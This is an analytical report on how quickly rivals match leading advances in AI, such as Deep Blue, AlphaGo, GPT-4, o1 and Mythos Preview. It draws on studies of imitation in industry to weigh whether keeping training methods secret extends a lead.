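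A rival's announcement raises a company's estimate of its own chance of success, which can make a project worth its cost. If the project would cost $10 million and success would be worth $50 million, a 10% chance of success gives an expected return of $5 million, but a 40% chance gives $20 million. The company will also be slower to give up after failed experiments, since it knows some version of the idea works.

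When rivals match an advance quickly, it is hard to tell how much it helped them to know it was possible, because they may have been close already. Landy had been trying to run a mile in under four minutes for years before Bannister did it. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer. Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must have had nearly everything it needed beforehand. AlphaGo's rivals took two years to match it, even though they knew that superhuman Go was possible.

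### Keeping up with less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Ho asks whether companies in their position can make up for a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Inventing better methods is the only one of these that could put a poorer company in the lead. DeepSeek, for example, developed the training formula above, and having little computing gives a company a reason to take risks on ideas that save it. But richer companies can test more ideas, because most of their computing goes to experiments. They also pay more, with junior researchers earning about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho therefore expects the richer companies to innovate faster,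 and points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models and reasoning models.

Copying other companies' methods saves research, but a company that learned a method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader kept improving its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. The leaders can copy too, especially when a poorer company publishes its work. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2–3%. He admits that the result is not directly comparable, but it does not suggest a benefit from others' research large enough to replace nine-tenths of a company's computing.

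Ho thinks distillation helps the most. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of R1's output, or some 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models that the Chinese company Alibaba had released. The table gives their scores on the mathematics contest, a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and the science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | Contest | MATH | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
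| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A saving measured on one benchmark can therefore be very misleading. Across a wider range of tasks, Ho estimates that distillation might reduce the computing needed by several times. One of his examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training.

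Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models. However, distilled models tend to be weak at recalling facts, and a company cannot distil a model that its rival keeps private. To become good at long tasks, a model must also be trained on its own attempts.

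Ho concludes that the three methods probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap, though he calls the evidence limited and allows for exceptions such as reasoning models. R1 looks like such an exception if the guess about o1 is right. But training compute doesn't include the experiments, and R1 had matched o1 on only some tests.

### How far open models trail

Many of the companies with less computing power publish their models' weights, so the gap between open and closed models roughly shows how well these companies keep up. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed ones by three months on average since the start of 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points on its index.

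Both figures favor the open models. For each day of 2026, Epoch took the best open model so far and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher instead, the lag grows from four months to six. The rate of progress also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, from June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

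Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to catch up after each big jump by closed models, and found that this time has roughly halved twice.

| Closed model that opened the period | Open model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
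| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Three points are weak evidence of a trend, and the first depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In December 2023 Mistral reported that its open model Mixtral equalled or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. By those tests, the first period would shrink to nine months, about as long as the second. The third period would be six months if it began with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks. Still, the shorter recovery times do not contradict Epoch's steady average, which also includes long stretches when the best closed models barely improved.

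A more basic objection is that companies do not release everything they have. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5, its public model of the same class. If a closed company holds a finished model for four months and an open one holds its model for one month, a six-month gap between their releases means a nine-month gap between the finished models. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new. This is a fair defence of the trend, but the true gap could be much larger than the public one.

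Benchmarks may also understate the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more specifically for public ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of benchmarks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after the announcement, and some observers thought it was as good as Mythos.

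Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks and placed that version seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

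The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the stronger version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish a difference, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second exercise, which no other model had completed.

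OpenAI probably matched Mythos Preview with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released on 9 July (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). By mid-August, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step exercise, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The institutes did not name the models, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the top two in Z.ai's separate tests on ExploitBench, another measure of hacking ability. If they were also the best two in the exercise, OpenAI took three months to match Mythos Preview, half the shortest time Anthropic had estimated.

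Open models took longer. Kimi K3, announced in July, completed the exercise once in 10 attempts and got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder reported that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the American models. That month, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this estimate did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's jump.

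Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on the benchmark CyberGym, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran that test itself, and Epoch AI had already judged the benchmark too easy to separate the best models. An October estimate in Epoch's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3's hacking ability six to seven months behind the closed models. Counting back from August, that makes it comparable to closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. But Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks two months after GLM-5.2's release, without a new base model. So a rival can sometimes catch up without repeating the longest and most expensive stage of training.

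### Two proofs on the same day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row,

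determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a larger grid, such as 20 × 20, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs let one simplify the grid without changing the answer. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

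Anthropic released its proof less than a day before OpenAI. OpenAI also released a computer-checkable version of its proof, so it had probably finished most of the work before it saw Anthropic's. This was therefore likely a case of multiple discovery rather than copying. The public dates do not show how long either company had its proof before releasing it.

That summer, two teams submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Members of both teams had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and both teams had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find the main ideas. Prabhanjan Ananth, one of the researchers, was not surprised, because "everybody has access to it".

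Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own models for VP ≠ VNP, so a shared model cannot explain that coincidence. The problem's fame may explain part of it, since both companies had reason to try it as soon as their models were good enough. Still, nobody outside the companies knows how many other problems both tried and only one solved.

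## Which explanations of long leads survive comparison

A lead of a year or two was normal for major new products in American manufacturing, though it looks remarkable in AI. Economists and sociologists have long studied why firms and laboratories are slow to imitate each other, and they offer several explanations that can be tested against the AI cases.

### How long imitation takes in industry

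In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. The table shows how many of the 129 industries had each median answer.

| New product | Less than 1 year | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | Longer, or not possible in time |
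|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 4 | 1 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 12 | 3 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 40 | 17 |

Most managers also thought that only a few firms, typically three to five, could duplicate a major product at all. These are informed opinions rather than records of dated events.

*Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, gives figures for 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing the original and took 70% as long, counting from the start of the imitator's research to the first sale. The figures varied widely between products. Mansfield used the innovator's estimates for 14 products that nobody had yet imitated. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work, often because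 the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

If imitation takes 70% as long as the original work, the length of a lead depends heavily on when rivals start. If a developer spends two years on a system, an average imitator that starts on the day of the announcement needs 17 months, but one that has already been working for a year needs only five more months. Driverless taxis roughly fit this pattern. Waymo took 11 years to launch, and its six rivals took about nine years on average, or 80% as long. But Cruise and Baidu launched less than two years after Waymo because they had started seven years before Waymo's launch.

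Rivals usually learned how a product worked before they could duplicate it, so for major products, ignorance of the design was often not the main obstacle. Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that the detailed workings of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year.

### Know-how that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge could explain why a published description is not enough. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins interviewed had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or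 had taken on someone from one.

The laser's builders withheld some details deliberately. One Canadian scientist said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors had seen the capacitor mounted close to the electrode. The electrodes, by contrast, did not need a precise shape. One laboratory gave up on machining them to one, and another used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

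Collins (2001) described a similar case, in which Western scientists could not repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire until groups from Glasgow and Moscow visited each other. But personal contact may not always be necessary, since a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced TEA laser.

AI developers have had much more success rebuilding systems from papers. Facebook rebuilt AlphaGo Zero without DeepMind's code, Meta rebuilt GPT-3 in 78 days, and several groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 from its description. A program doesn't depend on physical details such as the length of a wire, and its developers can write down most of its settings exactly. Tacit knowledge may have mattered more in Tencent's first, unsuccessful attempts to rebuild AlphaStar's league, but a shortage of computing power is a simpler explanation.

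### Rivals who cannot tell what worked

Lippman and Rumelt (1982), in *Uncertain Imitability*, showed mathematically how a firm can stay ahead even without economies of scale or market power. In their model, firms enter an industry one at a time, without knowing how efficient they will be. Suppose an attempt costs $10 million and one in five produces a business worth $40 million. The expected return is $8 million, less than the cost, so nobody else tries, and the firm that succeeded stays profitable. An announcement raises rivals' odds, but by less if they cannot tell which of the developer's choices produced the result. Economists call this uncertainty causal ambiguity. It cannot be the whole explanation, because in a later model, presented in *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage*, it is necessary but not sufficient for a lasting advantage in capability.

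An advance with more parts is also harder to copy. If a rival has a 95% chance of copying each part correctly, it gets all of them right 77% of the time with five parts but only 36% of the time with 20. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, modelled firms whose choices depend on one another, so that a small copying error does a lot of damage. Improving one choice at a time does not help much either, because a firm soon reaches a point where changing any one choice makes things worse. His model could explain why a strategy stays unmatched even though everyone can study it. AlphaFold 2 had this kind of dependence, since removing certain pairs of components hurt it much more than removing either one alone.

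Rivals with similar experience can match an advance more easily. In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) found that how long competitors took to imitate a product depended on how common the manufacturing knowledge was among them and on whether the innovator kept improving the product. By 2024 the leading AI companies all trained similar language models, which should have made it easier for them to match each other's advances.

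### What a rival needs besides the idea

A firm needs assets such as factories, marketing and after-sales service to sell an invention. Teece calls these complementary assets in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the market to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the business.

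Teece separates generic assets, which suit many purposes, from specialised ones, which a firm must develop for the product. GPUs are generic, so a company with enough money could assemble the hardware for a model like GPT-4 within about a year. Deep Blue's chess chips and the safety records of Waymo's cars were specialised, and nobody sold equivalents. These assets also affect how much a rival gains commercially from matching an advance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

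### The cases side by side

The grades for computing and parts in this table are rough judgements. "Method" means the developer published a usable description, even if it withheld the code.

| Advance | Lead | Disclosed at first | Computing barrier | Parts to integrate | Special data | Serious attempts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 5–6 years | Method | High (custom chips) | Several | None | Several |
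| AlphaGo | 12–26 months | Method | Moderate | Many | None | Several |
| AlphaGo Zero | About 16 months | Method | High | Few | None | Several |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 17 months | Method | High | Few | None | 2 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Unmatched when released after 7.5 months | Outline | Moderate | Many | None | 3 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 6 months, or 23 on antibodies | Method | Moderate to high | Several | None | At least 6 |
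| GPT-3 | 7–15 months | Method | High | Few | None | At least 4 |
| GPT-4 | About 12 months | Results | Very high | Unknown | Unknown | At least 4 |
| o1-preview | 4–8.5 months | Results, bare outline | Low for rivals with a strong model | Few | None known | Several |
| DALL-E 2 | 7 weeks | Method | Low | Few | None | At least 2 |
| Waymo | 20 months | Part of the method | Unknown | Many | Years of driving | At least 7 |
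| AlphaStar | No clear match | Method | High | Many | None | 3 |
| DeepNash (Stratego) | About 3 years | Method | High at first | Few | None | 1 |
| Pluribus (poker) | No public match | Method | Very low | Few | None | None public |

No single factor separates the long leads from the short ones. IBM and DeepMind published the methods behind some of the longest leads, while OpenAI hid most of the methods behind o1 and soon lost its lead. Waymo is the only case clearly distinguished by special data. Many of the longer leads were in work that required a lot of computing power, but Pluribus cost almost nothing to train and still no publicly known system has matched it. Comparing pairs of similar cases is more informative.

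### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind built both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, trained both mainly on public protein structures, and faced some of the same rivals. The main difference was how much it told those rivals. It described AlphaFold 2 in a talk and a short outline, and seven months later the best rival system was still clearly less accurate. When it released the full AlphaFold 3 method with pseudocode, two groups nearly equalled the system on several tasks within about six months.

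DeepMind initially withheld the code for both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, so missing code cannot explain why rivals matched AlphaFold 3 sooner. The fuller description of AlphaFold 3 could explain it, but the rivals of 2024 also had other advantages. They had studied AlphaFold 2's code for nearly three years, some had money from investors, and AlphaFold 3 was in some ways simpler to rebuild.

A full description was also not enough for every task, since rivals still took 23 months to match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies.

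### Go and chess

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero within two months of each other, and the two systems used nearly the same method. Facebook caught up in Go within seven months. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero took 17 months to catch up in chess, but they had less hardware and faced a harder test.

Comparing Facebook with Leela Zero, the volunteer Go project, avoids the problem of unequal tests. Both worked from the same paper and Leela Zero started first, but in spring 2018 it was far weaker than Facebook's program. Hardware may not account for the whole difference, but the comparison is the best evidence in any of these cases that computing power can decide who catches up first.

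Rivals matched AlphaGo Zero faster than the original AlphaGo, even though the original probably took far less computation to train, so computing power does not explain the difference. The original had many more separately designed parts, which fits Rivkin's argument about complexity. But the large companies may not have tried as hard before 2018, and by then they could also build on two years of work on the original.

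### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI kept the training methods of GPT-4 and o1 secret, and rivals badly wanted to match both models. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 stayed ahead of every rival for 352 days and the full version of o1 for 98. Secrecy may have lengthened both leads, but it does not explain why GPT-4's was more than three times as long.

Differences in how much extra compute rivals needed to catch up are a more promising explanation. GPT-4 took about eight times as much training compute as the largest known earlier model from a rival. But companies could match o1 by adding reasoning to models they already had, as DeepSeek did. This fits the regression evidence that compute accounts for most of the performance of the largest models.

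Comparing these two models is less conclusive because their releases were two years apart. By late 2024 OpenAI's rivals had more chips than in early 2023, and several were already publishing research on reasoning. Either change would have shortened o1's lead even if o1 had needed as much extra computing as GPT-4.

### StarCraft and Stratego

DeepMind trained both AlphaStar and DeepNash by self-play in games with hidden information, and published its methods. In StarCraft, a small company came close to the first version of AlphaStar after about 17 months, though only with one race on one map. In Stratego, no program matched DeepNash for about three years, until a mostly academic team overtook it with one trained on 16 GPUs for a week.

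DeepNash's lead in Stratego lasted longer than the lead in StarCraft, even though it was cheaper to close. The number of attempts is a likelier explanation than cost, since more groups tried StarCraft and only one serious attempt to beat DeepNash is known.

The team behind the 2025 Stratego program used newer methods, so its low cost does not prove that anyone could have built it as cheaply in 2022. The program was also almost certainly stronger than DeepNash, so another program might have matched DeepNash earlier without anyone noticing.

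### Whether new ideas take longer to match

More original ideas may have longer leads, but this is hard to test because originality is hard to measure. *How fast is this novel technology going to be a hit?*, by Pezzoni, Veugelers and Visentin, uses patents to trace how quickly other inventors reuse new technologies. Their VoxEU column explains that they count an idea as new if it combines certain components for the first time. By that standard, most of the advances in the table would be new, including AlphaGo's combination of tree search and neural networks.

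A rougher ranking by originality also doesn't support the expectation that more original advances take longer to match. Deep Blue's search followed a design from 1949, and GPT-4 was apparently a much larger version of a known kind of model, yet both had long leads. AlphaGo Zero's training loop and o1's reasoning were more original, but rivals had strong versions of each within nine months. AlphaFold 2 fits the expectation better, but it had many interacting parts as well as many new ideas, and either could explain its long lead.

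Long leads may last partly because ideas travel faster than working technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long knowledge takes to spread between firms and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

Originality can also delay rivals by making them slow to take an idea seriously. People told the inventors of the TEA laser that it could not work, and a journal rejected their first article because the referee did not find it particularly interesting. Chess programmers were slow to adopt the neural network design from shogi, possibly for a similar reason.

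### Few cases, all of them famous

Fourteen cases are too few to separate six explanations, especially as several causes often occur together. Waymo, for example, had many parts to integrate, special data and a patient owner. The table also cannot show how common long leads are, because the choice of cases favours them. People remember advances that went unmatched for years better than those that rivals matched in two weeks.

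The leads are not measured on a common scale either. AlphaFold 3's lead was six months on some tasks and 23 months on antibodies, a bigger difference than the one between GPT-4's lead and o1's. Choosing different tests could reorder much of the table.

Rivals have also become richer and more numerous. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek, 01.AI and Moonshot all started between 2021 and 2023. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of matching an advance within six months, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 49% with three rivals to 83% with eight, even though the advance is no easier to match.

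This could partly explain why o1's lead was shorter than GPT-4's, and why rivals came closer to AlphaFold 3 in the first months than they had to AlphaFold 2. It cannot explain the results in chess or Stratego, where the later advance took longer to match.

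## What long leads imply for keeping AI methods secret

AI companies now hide most of what they learn about training their best models, and some security researchers want them to hide more. How much time secrecy gains them depends on what is holding their rivals back.

### Why secrecy might buy little time

The argument against secrecy has three steps:

1. Rivals will soon have the same ideas on their own.
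2. A rival that has the idea can soon match the capability.
3. Guarding a method therefore buys little time.

Long leads are strong evidence against the claim that rivals can quickly match an advance once they know how it works. Rivals could read how Deep Blue and AlphaGo worked, and still took years to match them. But these leads are weak evidence about whether rivals would have had the ideas on their own, because the developers had already explained those ideas.

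The evidence is mixed on whether rivals would find a secret method independently. Anthony and his colleagues found AlphaGo Zero's training loop independently, and Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), an essay for the safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. But studies of science have estimated the chance that somebody else finds a given idea at only a few per cent a year, though few scientific problems attract as many competing teams as language models do.

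Rejecting step 2 does not make secrecy valuable, however. If rivals who know a method still need a year to get the chips, hiding the method may change nothing. Suppose rivals need *i* months to work out the method without help and *r* months to get everything else ready, and can do both at once. Then

months added by secrecy = *i* − *r*, or zero if *r* is larger

If rivals need six months to find the method and ten to assemble the chips, and can do both at once, secrecy adds nothing to the leader's head start. GPT-4 was probably close to this case, because building a model that large took most of a year anyway. If rivals already have the chips, secrecy adds the full six months. This calculation underestimates the value of secrecy when rivals can't prepare until they know the method, or won't spend the money until they are sure it works.

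### Why a long lead does not prove that secrets matter

Several of the longest leads, including those of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, involved no secret method, so something other than secrecy held rivals back. This is the main flaw in the pro-secrecy argument that what some companies knew must have been worth guarding because they stayed ahead for years.

Rivals took 7 to 15 months to match GPT-3, whose method OpenAI published, and about 12 months to match GPT-4, whose method it kept secret. Secrecy made no obvious difference, but rivals were richer and more eager in 2023, so GPT-4's lead might have been shorter if OpenAI had published the method.

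A good reply is that a paper never describes the whole method. It may leave out settings, failed experiments or working code, and these may be what rivals lacked. AlphaFold 2 is the best evidence for this. Baker's team knew its main ideas and still fell clearly short, while rivals with the full description of AlphaFold 3 came closer to matching it. Go is evidence against this, since the settings missing from DeepMind's papers did not delay Facebook for long.

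### How much time the missing details cost

Cottier also estimated how much time individual publication decisions cost or saved the groups that followed GPT-3.

| Decision | Affected model | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld its training code | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 2 months slower | 1–6 months |
| OpenAI withheld its training code | OPT-175B (Meta) | 2 weeks slower | 1–6 weeks |
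| Large datasets and the code to prepare them were unavailable | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks slower | 1–10 weeks |
| OpenAI published its training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks faster | 0–6 weeks |

These estimates of time saved are one researcher's judgements, based partly on how long each group worked on its software. They are small compared with the leads. The two weeks estimated for Meta is almost a fifth of the 78 days it spent on OPT-175B, but only about 2% of the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. With the code and data, EleutherAI would have finished perhaps three months sooner, but it would still have lacked the computing power to equal GPT-3.

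The missing code delayed EleutherAI, whose contributors mostly worked part-time, about four times as long as it delayed Meta. Withholding code is therefore most effective against small groups, which are rarely the rivals a leading company fears most. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing such code a year or more late would speed up the largest developers by no more than a month, because they had already written their own.

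Other groups can also undo a company's secrecy. EleutherAI assembled and published a large collection of training text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Meta and the developers of BLOOM both said they were sharing their models because the leading companies restricted access to theirs.

Cottier guessed that another group would have found the idea in about six months. That guess is more relevant to what OpenAI would have gained by hiding the whole idea than his figures for code and data, which are of little use for this question.

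### What a secret is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful case for secrecy in 2024. He argued in Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* that AI companies' secrets could be worth as much to China as 10 to 100 times more computing power. His reasoning starts from the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, which he put at half a factor of ten a year, or about 3.2 times. If a company keeps all of this progress to itself for *t* years, then

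value of its secrets, as a multiple of compute = 10^(*t*/2)

At that rate, a secret that lasts six months is worth 1.8 times as much compute, and one that lasts two years is worth ten times as much. A secret has to last four years to be worth a hundred times as much, so the dispute is mostly about how long secrets last.

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could prevent leaks. He attributed the strength of open models at the time to the years when everyone published, and predicted that the gap would widen. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models of 2026 trailed by only four to six months. This is evidence against his forecast, but it isn't conclusive, because he also predicted that the secrets would leak. Distillation can also narrow the gap in capability without giving rivals the leader's methods, so, as Shlegeris points out, that gap understates how far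 behind the open developers' methods are.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks the secrets are valuable. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and asked the American government for more help against industrial espionage. The figure is plausible, although Amodei has an obvious interest in protecting his company. It is also modest for this industry, since he said in the same conversation that Anthropic and DeepSeek had each spent billions on research and development. A rich rival could therefore make up for lacking any one such secret by spending more, but lacking dozens would be harder to make up for.

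Shlegeris takes nearly the opposite view. He guesses that working inside a leading AI company would be about as useful to him as seeing public information, including rumours, two and a half months early. The company employees he asked gave similar answers. He doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", since open models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data. But his estimate is for somebody trying to make AI safe, and an engineer building a rival model might value the same information much more. An employee also learns only one company's secrets.

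*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between stealing a model's weights and stealing a method. A thief who has the weights can run the model immediately. A stolen method can improve several generations of models, but only if the user has enough chips, data and skilled engineers, so a thief who lacks these would have to sell it to someone who has them. The report takes no position on which methods companies should keep secret.

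This weakens one of Aschenbrenner's arguments. Critics say that strict security would slow American research by 10%. He replies that keeping 90% of the progress as a lead is better than keeping none. But a leak would not wipe out the whole lead at once, just as publishing AlphaFold 3's method did not. His point about incentives is stronger. A company that accepts the slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors, even if the country would gain from every company accepting it.

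### The turn away from publishing

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising they could keep publishing. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, reports that this changed after ChatGPT, when the leading companies began asking employees to keep quiet about their results. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the main exception at the time.

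Google DeepMind followed in 2025 with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often also had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 transformer paper, which introduced the design that OpenAI's models use. By Aschenbrenner's formula, withholding everything for six months would be worth as much as having 1.8 times the compute, and an embargo on selected papers would be worth less.

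The transformer has become a warning to other companies about disclosing their methods. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, that Google patented parts of it but nobody paid Google for using it. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still rely on a patent, whereas AI companies usually gain little by disclosing a method. The article also describes a study of 317 AI start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, which found that over half had never led a research paper. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies describe their models, so it understates how much they disclose.

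A company that keeps its methods secret also gives up the benefits of publishing. Cottier thought that companies published details to make their results credible and to help them hire researchers who wanted recognition. Secrecy harms outsiders too. Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the start-up Imbue, told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities, and that secrecy had already held back academic research. Secrecy can also hinder safety checks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets.

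### Whether companies can keep their secrets

Companies sometimes give away secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Days earlier it had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Rivals probably learned little about how Anthropic trains its models from the code, since it ran a product, but the two lapses show how easily a fast-moving company can lose control of its files.

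Methods are harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Employees need to discuss methods, write them down and put them into code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

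Aschenbrenner thinks companies can keep their methods secret. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. He also cites trading firms, whose employees could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor but rarely do.

Protecting AI methods from ordinary criminals and opportunists costs little, but stopping the most capable governments could require isolated buildings, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted broadly accepted that such measures would be necessary and very costly, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

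### Where secrecy would add the most time

Secrecy would extend a lead most when rivals could build the advance quickly if they knew how, but were unlikely to work out the method. The clearest example is a new training technique that needs no extra chips, especially if rivals can't infer it from the finished model. Hiding the method would have helped much less with Deep Blue, whose rivals had no custom chips, or Waymo, whose rivals still had to accumulate driving miles, and it would have made no difference for a game that no one else wanted to master.

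A system with many interacting parts is another good candidate for secrecy, because a rival can know the main ideas without knowing how to fit them together. IsoDDE may be an example, although private data could also explain its lead.

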